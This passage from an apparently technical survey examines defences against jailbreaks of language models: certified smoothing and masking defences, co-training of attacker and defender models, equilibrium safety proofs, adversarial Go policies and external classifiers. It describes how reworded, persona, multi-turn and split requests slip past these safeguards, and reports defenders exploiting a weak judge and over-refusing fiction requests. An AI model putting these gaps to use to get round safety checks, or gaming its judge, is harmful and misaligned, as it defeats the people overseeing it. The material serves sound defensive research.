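For a 95% guarantee, α, the probability that the model refuses a given copy, has to be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. The theorem doesn't limit the attacker's changes, but the defender has to know α for the attack in question. If an attack lowers α below one half, the majority probably won't refuse. When α is 0.4, for example, a majority of 100 copies refuses only about 3% of the time. Lin and colleagues report good results against several attacks, including adaptive ones, but these measurements don't bound α for the next attack.

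### Hiding most of the request

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to certify a decision without assuming anything about how fragile an attack is. The method makes many copies of the user's message, hides a random selection of tokens in each, asks the model for a verdict on what remains, and takes the majority verdict. If an attacker has replaced r tokens, some copies will hide all of them, and those copies are identical to copies of the original request with the same tokens hidden.

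Let ρ be the share of copies that hide every replaced token. In the worst case, the attacker controls the verdict on all the others. The proof shows that the majority can't change if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

The published theorem instead has 1 − 2ρ on the right, a weaker requirement that doesn't follow from the proof. The left side is never more than 1, so a valid certificate needs ρ above one half. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens. A single replaced token is then hidden in only 30% of copies, so the proof certifies nothing. The median radius of eight tokens they report for this setting therefore has no valid proof.

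A defender can get a valid certificate by hiding much more of the message. With 10% of a 100-token message visible, the proof covers up to six replaced tokens if about 98% of the copies get the same verdict. But at that setting the model scored 34.2% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 68.3% with 90% of the tokens visible. Cheng and colleagues also used 100,000 copies to derive their bounds, which takes a lot of computing.

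In their tests on Llama 3 with 70% of tokens visible, the success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result doesn't depend on the faulty theorem, but it applies only to the attack they ran.

### Why a paraphrase falls outside

A user who rewords a request may replace nearly every token and keep the meaning. Erase-and-check can't recover the original request by deleting words from the new version. The token-hiding certificate covers only a handful of replacements, fewer than a full paraphrase makes. The filter or model may still recognise the reworded request, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

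SmoothLLM's certificate has a different weakness. Its proof assumes that an attack fails when a few characters are changed, but a request reworded in fluent language may still work because it usually keeps its meaning after a few typing errors. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that an attack using ordinary language survived more changes than a gradient-based one, and they leave changes of meaning to future work.

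A certificate could instead apply to the model's output. *C-SafeGen* (2026) proposes both theoretical bounds on the risk of generated text and a way of choosing words that enforces safety constraints. Certifying the output avoids the need to list every possible rewording of a request, but the bound still depends on a reliable way to tell which outputs are harmful.

Users can also split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) shows why a defender who doesn't know which combination of parts is dangerous may have to block many harmless combinations to certify safety. Suppose there are 20 possible parts and one combination of three is harmful, which leaves 1,140 candidates. A harmless conversation that contains five of the parts rules out the ten combinations of three within it, so 50 such conversations rule out at most 500. To be certain of catching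 the harmful combination, the defender would have to block at least 640 combinations, all but one of which are harmless.

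## Training an attacking and a defending language model together

Certificates do not cover a thoroughly reworded request, but a developer can train a second language model to search for rewordings that work. This attacker disguises forbidden requests in ordinary language, the defender replies, and the developer trains both models on the outcome. As the defender learns to recognise one disguise, the attacker gets more reward for finding another.

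Four recent methods train an attacker and a defender together: Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues), AdvGame (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*), *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) and *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Models | Payoffs for safety | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | Zero-sum | Both roles at every step |
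| AdvGame | Two | Not zero-sum | Both models at every step |
| MAGIC | Two | Zero-sum | In turns of 15 steps |
| CHASE | Two | Not zero-sum | One long training run each |

### One round of training

A round of Self-RedTeam goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a *seed*, a plainly worded request. Half of the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a phishing email, and half are harmless.
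2. The attacker rewrites the seed to mislead the defender. It writes out some reasoning first, but the program passes on only the finished request.
3. The defender reads that request, without the seed, and replies.
4. A *judge model*, a language model that scores text, labels the request as harmful or harmless. It also labels the reply as harmful or harmless, and as a refusal or an answer.
5. The program turns these labels into a reward for each role and adjusts the model so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

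The defender gains reward for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses reward for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward for each outcome is the negative of the defender's. Both roles get a small extra reward for using the right format.

AdvGame replaces the labels with comparisons, because judge models are better at choosing between two replies than at giving consistent scores. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender writes two replies to each version. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares those two replies to decide which version was the better attack. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly better defender than the current one.

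Each comparison produces a winning text y_w and a losing text y_l. Let π be the probability that the model now gives to a text, and π₀ the probability that the original model gave it. Training lowers the loss

−log σ( β log [ π(y_w) π₀(y_l) / ( π₀(y_w) π(y_l) ) ] ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If the model has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, the fraction in square brackets is 4 and the loss falls to 0.63.

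### Harmless seeds and faithful rewrites

If every seed were harmful, the defender could get the maximum score by refusing everything. Harmless seeds prevent this because the defender loses if it refuses them. The attacker's task with these seeds is to make an innocent request look suspicious.

The way a request is disguised matters as well as the seed request itself. Wen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5 7B on plain harmful requests, with no attacker. It still answered 99.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous, but only 49.6% of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. It had apparently learned to treat an elaborate disguise as a sign of harm.

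The attacker must also keep the seed's meaning. Suppose it turns a request for a phishing email into a question about how to spot one, and the defender gives a helpful answer. A program that judges the reply against the original seed will reward the attacker for a jailbreak that didn't happen and train the defender to refuse to answer useful questions.

Self-RedTeam gives the attacker a bonus if the judge puts the rewrite in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless. AdvGame's judge checks whether the rewrite preserves the seed's meaning, and a rewrite that fails this check can never win a comparison. MAGIC instructs the attacker to rewrite faithfully, but its reward formula has no term for faithfulness, so an attacker that can't get a harmful reply scores higher by changing the subject to something harmless. If the attacker keeps to a harmful seed and the defender refuses, the defender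 gets 1 for a harmless reply and 0.5 for the refusal, and the attacker gets −1.5. If the attacker changes the subject and the defender answers, the defender gets 1 but loses 0.5, and the attacker gets only −0.5.

CHASE closes this loophole by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how convincing and specific the defender's reply is, and is zero if the defender refuses. The other measures how well the reply fulfils the original intent. Suppose one rewrite abandons the harmful request and scores 1.0 and 0.1, while another scores 0.5 on both. The first has the higher sum (1.1 against 1.0), but the second has the higher product (0.25 against 0.10).

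### One model or two

Liu and colleagues use a single model for both roles partly to save memory, since training a second model would roughly double the memory needed. They also want the model to find and correct its own blind spots. Because the two roles pull the same parameters in opposite directions, they rescale each role's rewards separately, which they found critical.

The other three groups use separate models for attack and defence. Wen and colleagues argue that the opposite goals would produce conflicting updates in a shared model. Paulus and colleagues add that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender.

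Sharing one model between the two roles can also weaken the attacker, because safety training carries over into the attacking role. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker based on Llama 3.1 8B refused to write 25% of its attacks, while attackers based on three Qwen2.5 models refused at most 0.11%. The problem seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

When the attacker and defender are separate models, developers can choose an attacker that does not refuse to write attacks. For their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama with its refusals removed. Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker on thousands of example rewrites in 20 styles, with reasoning supplied by another model. Markasserithodi and colleagues gave their attacker no examples of jailbreaks, so that it would find its own methods.

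### The gibberish objection

Liu and colleagues chose a zero-sum game partly because it lets them prove that a defender at equilibrium would be safe. Paulus and colleagues object that a zero-sum attacker can win without causing any harm.

In AdvGame, the ideal reply to a harmful request is a *deflection*, which engages with the subject and offers safe, related information. A zero-sum attacker is rewarded whenever the deflection is bad, so it can win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker on harmful seeds for replies that comply with the request. On harmless seeds, it rewards the defender for complying and the attacker for drawing a deflection. The table shows the difference for a harmful seed, with made-up scores out of 10.

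| Defender's reply | Deflection | Compliance | Zero-sum attacker gets | AdvGame attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and relevant | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker receives as much reward when the defender produces gibberish as when it gives a harmful answer, and gibberish may well be easier to cause. The AdvGame attacker receives no reward for gibberish.

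The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam, whose judge assigns labels instead of rating deflections. The judge would probably label gibberish as harmless but not a refusal, so on a harmful request the attacker would lose one part of its reward and gain the other. On a harmless request, gibberish would count in the defender's favour.

No ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time) tests the effect of the payoffs alone. The nearest comparison is a version of AdvGame that trains on numerical scores, as Self-RedTeam does, but keeps the separate models and swapped payoffs. On Qwen2.5 7B, disguised requests from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded 22.3% of the time against this version and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the rates were closer, at 14.9% and 16.8%. The separate models, the swapped payoffs or the different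 judges used in training could explain these differences.

### Taking turns

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame train the attacker and the defender at every step. MAGIC freezes the attacker for 15 steps while the defender trains, then freezes the defender for 15 steps while the attacker trains. Wen and colleagues chose this order because a real attacker writes a prompt first and the defender responds to it. The attacker should therefore practise against a defender that has had time to adapt.

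Paulus and colleagues consider alternating between training the attacker and the defender inefficient and potentially unstable. The linear classifiers of Balcan and colleagues did cycle when each side fully retrained against the other, but 15 small steps are far less than full retraining. When Wen and colleagues played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, the contest appeared to settle.

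CHASE takes much longer turns. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the attacker against an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B, collected about 800 successful rewrites, and then trained the defender on them. Reinforcement learning worked poorly at this point because it learns from differences between several replies to the same prompt, and the model complied with nearly every disguised request. After this stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites.

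They then had the model write many varied replies to each rewrite, kept the best refusals, and trained the model to imitate them. If the model never refused a rewrite, another model wrote the refusal. They also mixed answers to harmless requests into the training data to discourage over-refusal.

### Results and costs

All the defenders were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Other models judged almost all of the replies. The table gives results for AdvGame. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply. HarmBench here means ready-made jailbreaks. PAIR is an adaptive attack in which a language model revises its request after seeing each reply.

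| | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Attack success: WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| Attack success: persona prompts | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Attack success: PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| Attack success: gradient-based search | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
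| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |

The gains are large against attacks in ordinary language, which AdvGame trains on, but smaller against the gradient-based search, which produces unreadable strings. Persona prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules, still worked on Llama 42% of the time.

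The Llama model also refused three in ten harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. XSTest did not detect this because its prompts contain alarming words but are not phrased like jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to generate enough harmless requests of this kind for the defender to train on. On Llama, the version of AdvGame that trains on numerical scores cut HarmBench attack success to 1.7%, but the resulting model answered only 45.6% of these harmless requests.

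AdvGame training used 16 H200 processors for up to 48 hours, or as many as 768 processor-hours. Self-RedTeam used four for two to four hours, or 8 to 16 processor-hours. In the AdvGame tests on Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam was a much weaker defence, and attacks succeeded against it 16.8% of the time on HarmBench and 37.2% under PAIR. AdvGame's lead may be partly due to its use of more compute.

In their own tests of the same model, Liu and colleagues reduced attack success on HarmBench from 27.8% to 16.1%, and PAIR's success from 30.5% to 18.5%. Long conversations remained a serious weakness. Before training, an attack that spreads each request over three turns and tries ten different plans succeeded on 88%, 88% and 76% of requests against the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. After training, it still succeeded on 62%, 80% and 66%. The test had only 50 requests, so the improvement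 on the 7-billion-parameter model amounts to four requests. MAGIC did little better in a similar test on that model, reducing attack success from 94.9% to 85.4%.

Markasserithodi and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for convincing, specific help. Across five kinds of attack that CHASE had not trained on, the average score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. After three cycles of training, the reduction reached 76.0%, though each cycle added less than the one before.

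The gains from the first cycle were uneven. On one of the two benchmarks, the defender refused 11% of requests under the PAIR attack both before and after training, so its score improved only because its harmful answers became less useful. On the same benchmark, attacks that translate requests into less common languages worked slightly better after training than before.

CHASE had serious drawbacks. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of XSTest and 8% of the XSTest questions about games or fiction. Its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider the refusals acceptable because so many real jailbreaks use fiction, though novelists and game designers would probably disagree.

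Comparisons between these methods need care, because the same method can score very differently when another group trains or tests it. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy of Self-RedTeam on Llama, and it answered 72.8% of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, while Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6%. Latent adversarial training scored higher in the AdvGame tests, where a published Llama model trained that way answered 62% of XSTest, than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, whose own version answered almost none.

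### How much the game adds

All four methods combine several changes, including an adapting attacker. Paulus and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on Qwen2.5 7B. In one run, they froze the attacker, which still wrote a new disguise for every seed but did not improve. In another, the judge scored each reply separately instead of comparing two. In a third, the current models generated the training texts. AdvGame normally uses smoothed copies of both models for this, with parameters averaged over recent steps.

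| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Persona prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Separate scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No smoothed copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |

Training with a frozen attacker still achieved between 82% and 99% of the full reduction in attack success. The judge and the sampling method mattered far more than whether the attacker was trained. Training the attacker did halve the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. However, all three tests used ready-made prompts, and training with an adapting attacker might help more against attackers who also adapt.

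Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on a fixed set of requests. When both also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general skills, self-play lowered attack success against Qwen2.5 7B from 56.6% to 48.9% on WildJailbreak but made no difference on HarmBench (16.1% against 15.9%). Without the ordinary conversations, self-play lowered attack success much more, from 59.4% to 31.8% on WildJailbreak and from 13.2% to 7.6% on HarmBench, but both models trained this way became much worse at following instructions.

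This comparison also favours self-play because the attacker's rewrites gave it 50% more training examples. Some of the benefit may come from training on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker adapts.

In MAGIC, training the attacker along with the defender reduced over-refusal but not attack success. On Qwen2.5 7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained against a frozen attacker and 19.8% of the time against one trained with the full method. But the defender trained against a frozen attacker answered 81.2% of XSTest prompts, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and its win rate on a test of instruction-following was 23.5%, compared with 33.2%.

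The strongest argument for co-training is that it keeps the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks ended up using one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. CHASE offers some evidence that the choice of training attacks affects the defender. When Markasserithodi and colleagues replaced their attacker's rewrites with PAIR's and kept everything else the same, the average harm score fell by 28.6% instead of 43.2%. But that experiment didn't compare an adapting attacker with a frozen one, so a large and varied fixed collection of attacks might work as well as an adapting attacker.

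### Training against a fallible judge

The defender is trained to satisfy a judge, so it can learn any behaviour the judge wrongly approves of. Paulus and colleagues saw signs of this when their judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them. Training rewards looked better, but attacks on HarmBench succeeded three times as often. Rewards were also higher when they used a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of a 32-billion-parameter one, and they suspect that the models were exploiting the smaller judge's weaknesses. A developer who looked only at training rewards would have chosen the worse judge both times.

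Testing a defender with a different judge from the one used in training partly checks whether its gains depend on the training judge. Liu and colleagues trained a defender with Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested it with WildGuard. This defender did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard itself, which is hard to explain if the gains came from fitting a particular judge's scoring. The check is only partial because both judges can make the same mistakes.

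The results for MAGIC show how much can depend on which model judges the tests. Qwen3Guard provided the rewards in training and also judged most of the tests on the Qwen models. By its count, plain harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded 25.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5 7B and 1.9% of the time against the trained model. In a separate test judged by GPT-4o, the rate for the original model was almost the same, at 25.6%, but the rate for the trained model was 13.4%, about seven times Qwen3Guard's figure.

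Exploitation of the training judge may not fully explain the gap. Self-RedTeam, which trained with WildGuard, showed a similar gap on the same two tests (4.7% and 19.4%), so differences in the judges' standards or the test set-up probably contributed. Human checking was limited to 100 replies, which three of the CHASE researchers rated by hand. Their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the judge that rated intent. This supports using the judge on ordinary replies, but training selects for the unusual ones that the judge scores wrongly.

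## What a safety guarantee at equilibrium proves

Every defender in the previous section still produced unsafe replies to some attacks after training. But Liu and colleagues prove for Self-RedTeam that if the attacker and the defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe. Wen and colleagues prove a stronger version for MAGIC. Both proofs are short and depend heavily on their assumptions.

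### The proof in two steps

The Self-RedTeam theorem applies to an idealised game in which a judge gives each reply a score r between −1 and 1. A harmful reply scores −1, a safe reply scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it.

1. The defender can always refuse. If it refused everything, it would score 0 whatever the attacker sent. At equilibrium the defender cannot gain by changing its strategy, so its average score v is at least 0.
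2. The attacker can always switch to a single prompt. Take any prompt y and suppose the attacker sends nothing else. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so the defender's expected score on y is at least v.

Together, these steps give

E[r | y] ≥ v ≥ 0 for every prompt y.

If the defender always gives the same reply to y, that reply scores at least 0 and is therefore safe. The published proof treats replies this way. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different replies. The inequality then shows only that their average score is at least 0.

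### Prompts that the attacker never sends

An average score of 0 can include many harmful replies. Suppose the attacker has two prompts, P and Q. On P, the defender can do no better than refuse and score 0. On Q, the defender could always give a helpful and safe answer worth +1, but it does so only half the time and gives a harmful answer worth −1 the other half, so its average on Q is also 0.

If the attacker always sends P, the game is at a Nash equilibrium. The attacker would gain nothing by switching to Q, because the average payoff from Q is also 0, and the defender would gain nothing by improving its replies to Q, because the attacker never sends Q. Yet a user who did send Q would get a harmful answer half the time.

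At equilibrium, the defender never gives a harmful reply to a prompt that the attacker sends, because it could raise its average payoff by refusing instead. But real users can send prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, and the defender's replies to those may be harmful.

Wen and colleagues point out this weakness and fix it by requiring a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which players choose their best move in every situation the game allows, including those that never come up. The defender must therefore have a best reply to every possible prompt.

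To see why this is enough, let M be the highest score any reply to a given prompt can get. A refusal scores at least 0, so M is at least 0. An optimal defender gives only replies that score M, since it could raise its average by replacing any lower-scoring reply with one that scores M. Every reply it might give is therefore safe. In the example, tossing a coin on Q averages 0 while the helpful answer scores 1, so the coin toss is not a best reply.

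In this proof, safety follows from the defender's optimality alone. Paulus and colleagues similarly observe that in AdvGame the best defender is the same whatever the attacker does, and that its best reply to each prompt can be worked out separately.

The attacker still matters in practice because nobody can train a model on every prompt, and the attacker finds prompts on which the defender's replies are far from optimal. This fits the finding that AdvGame kept most of its benefit when its attacker stopped learning.

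### Testing the assumptions

In both theorems, a reply counts as safe if the judge scores it at least 0. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a helpful one and scores it +0.5, while a refusal scores 0, the optimal defender will give the harmful answer, and that answer will count as safe.

Liu and colleagues tested a trained defender with other judges. Such tests can support the training method, but the theorem applies only if the judge never gives a harmful reply the top score.

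The proofs also assume that refusal scores at least 0 on every prompt. MAGIC gives the defender 1 point for a harmless reply and 0.5 for correctly choosing whether to refuse, and deducts the same amounts for mistakes. The assumption holds because even refusing a harmless request scores 0.5 (1 − 0.5). If a developer worried about over-refusal raised the amount for the refusal decision from 0.5 to 2, refusing a harmless request would score −1 and answering it with something harmful would score +1, so the developer could no longer tell from the total score whether a reply was safe.

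Even when refusal does score 0, the Self-RedTeam theorem does not guarantee a useful model. A defender that refuses everything satisfies its conclusion perfectly.

Another assumption is that the attacker can send any prompt. In training, however, Liu and colleagues drew on 26,000 seed requests, had the attacker rewrite half of them, and limited prompts to 2,048 tokens. Paulus and colleagues deliberately cover only attacks in natural language and leave unreadable strings to separate filters. The MAGIC theorem avoids this assumption by requiring an optimal reply to every prompt, but there is little reason to expect training to produce optimal replies to prompts unlike any the defender has seen.

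The least realistic assumption is that training converges exactly to an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium it describes, and Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless replies to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, but the trained Qwen2.5 7B model gave harmful replies to about half of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The defender was therefore not optimal on those requests. Disagreement between judges cannot explain the gap, because WildGuard provided both the training rewards and the test scores.

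Finally, the theorem leaves out Self-RedTeam's extra rewards for correct formatting and faithful rewrites, which make the full game non-zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as approximations to strict rules about which strategies are allowed, and argue that the theorem still holds under such rules.

That argument has a gap. The suggested rules forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests and require that the attacker can still write them. But the first step of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, and the second on an attacker that sends only one prompt. Handling harmful and harmless requests separately can repair the proof, because the comparison is then with a defender that refuses only the harmful ones. This requires the developer to assume that the defender can always tell the two kinds apart, which is difficult when a harmful request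 is well disguised.

The penalty for drifting from the original model has a similar effect. In AdvGame, the optimal defender multiplies the original model's probability of each reply by e^(R/β), where R is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Every reply the original model could give therefore remains possible. With β = 0.1, if the judge rewards a harmful reply 1 point less than a safe one, the harmful reply's probability relative to the safe one falls by a factor of about 22,000. If the rewards differ by only 0.1 points, the factor is 2.7. So even at the exact equilibrium, the defender can give harmful replies that the judge scores almost as highly as safe ones.

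### Close to equilibrium, with many attempts

Suppose that harmful replies score −1 and all others score 0, so the best possible average is 0. If training brings the defender within 0.01 of this on every prompt, a single attempt may succeed 1% of the time. For n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 95% for 300 attempts. Reducing the shortfall to 0.001 only raises the number of attempts needed to about 3,000. To keep an attacker with 300 attempts below a 5% chance of success, the defender would need a shortfall of less than about 0.00017.

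Training also controls the average shortfall more directly than the shortfall on each prompt. If the defender always fails on one prompt that makes up 1% of the attacker's requests, the average shortfall is again 0.01, but a user who finds that prompt will succeed every time.

If no prompt works more than 1% of the time, an attacker who studies earlier replies still has at most a 1% chance on the next attempt. But if failures are concentrated on a few prompts, studying replies can help the attacker find those prompts.

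Evidence from OpenAI suggests that searching helps the attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had a language model try to make one of the company's GPT-5 models break its developer's instructions. They counted a case as a success if at least one attempt worked. For the same number of queries, an attacker that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next succeeded in more cases than one making independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of queries. However, an operator may ban the account before the attacker has made many queries.

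### Replies that help the attacker later

In a conversation, the user can build each request on earlier replies, which gives them more than extra attempts. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models this as a game played over several turns. The defender can accept a request, reject it, or redirect the user by declining and offering something safe. If a jailbreak succeeds, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise, both get 0.

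In the paper's example, a user asks the model to play a character who would give dangerous advice. Rejecting the request is safe. Redirecting is also safe at first, but it keeps the conversation going, so the user can follow up with a question that takes the character for granted. If the defender accepts that question, redirecting has only delayed the jailbreak.

Han and Zhu find the defender's best reply by *backward induction*. They start from the possible endings and work back, assuming at each point that the attacker will choose the most damaging follow-up. If the follow-up question would succeed 20% of the time, redirecting is worth −0.2 to the defender and rejecting is worth 0, but a judge that evaluated only the immediate reply would rate both as safe.

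Looking ahead helps in this example only because the defender has a 20% chance of failing later. A defender that never made mistakes would reject the follow-up, so redirecting would do no harm. The defender also earns nothing for helping anyone, so it could play this game perfectly by rejecting every request.

The MAGIC argument extends to conversations if we treat everything said so far as the prompt and require a best reply at every point. The judge must score the whole conversation, because several harmless-looking replies may add up to harmful help, and a refusal on the last turn doesn't undo the earlier replies. The published theorems for MAGIC and Self-RedTeam cover only single exchanges, and attacks spread over several turns succeeded on at least 80% of requests against both methods' 7-billion-parameter Qwen defenders.

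Nobody can work through every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu use a local condition. They call the defence stable at a given point if the current prompt fails and the average success rate of similar prompts is at most a small number ε. This is a weak requirement, because the average can be low even if one of those similar prompts always works.

Han and Zhu's defence simulates follow-ups that an attacker might try and stores those that would work, along with any real attacks that have succeeded. It then blocks new prompts close in meaning to a stored one. In 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two automated attackers averaged 79.0 jailbreaks without the defence and 39.4 with it. The benefit was smaller on Llama 3.1 70B, where the average over 100 rounds fell from 33.8 to 27.2, compared with a fall from 46.4 to 17.7 on DeepSeek-V3. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of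 blocks that ordinary users would notice little, but they did not test the defence on harmless requests.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak opponents

The board game Go allows a cleaner test of whether training reaches an equilibrium. The rules determine the winner, so no fallible judge is needed. The game is zero-sum, and an opponent can play any legal move. The strongest programs learn through self-play, and researchers have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. Against a program playing an equilibrium strategy, no opponent can do better than the value of the game. A program's *exploitability* is how far its most effective opponent can exceed that value.

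Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They kept KataGo fixed during the training. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters.

The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. After blocking this trick, the researchers trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training the second attacker took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman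 strength. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of games.

Both attackers had found specific mistakes in KataGo's play that self-play had not removed. They were not better Go players than KataGo, since both lost to human amateurs. Human experts then learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

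| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence most closely resembles training an attacking and a defending language model together. By the end, the program lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. The new attacker that won 81% of games needed less than 5% as much computation as the defence. More search offered some protection. This attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, but the attacker from the final round of training still won 42% at 65,536.

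Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring strategy. People find them all easy to defend against once they understand the idea, but the programs had learned to handle only particular examples. The weakness may have lasted. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Go champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat top programs by deliberately playing in a chaotic, seemingly foolish way.

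These results make it risky to infer an equilibrium just because a contest has settled down, as the one between MAGIC's attacker and defender appeared to do. A better test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it. *GARIP* (2026) applies this test to simpler games and reports that a newly trained opponent won 79% of Connect Four games against a program trained by ordinary self-play. The comparison with chatbots is limited, however, because a chatbot can fall back on refusing, while a Go program has no move that is always safe.

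Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore unusual strategies. They suggest training methods that can discover a wider range of strategies. In a related approach, OpenAI's GPT-Red trains an attacker against a varied group of defenders that are learning at the same time. It focuses mainly on prompt injection and uses about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker found successful attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model it faced, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, the company's most robust model against prompt injection at the time. Wallace and colleagues still write that robustness "remains far from solved".

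## Filters outside the model and their proved limits

Training an attacker and a defender together is meant to teach the model itself to recognise harmful requests. An operator can instead leave the model unchanged and add *classifiers*, which are separate, usually smaller models that read each request, each reply or both, and block whatever looks harmful.

Training the model adds no computation to each reply, and the model classifies a request using the whole conversation and its own internal processing. But correcting its errors means retraining it, which can damage its other abilities. An operator can retrain a separate classifier without changing the model, but the classifier has to run on every request, and most classifiers take only text as input.

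Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned to classifiers partly because training against successful attacks didn't generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a sample of requests from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to 16% of the requests, and a safety-trained one to 14%. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many attackers had altered their questions to get past the classifiers.

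Those classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have used them. An improved version refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. It also did even better on the attackers' requests, although they had not been targeting it.

### What training leaves behind

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture,

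P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved one before the model has read anything. A prompt changes these weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses.

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is 100 times likelier under P₋ than under P₊. Three such sentences make the two components equally likely, and a fourth makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour of the ill-behaved one. If further training made α a million times smaller, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

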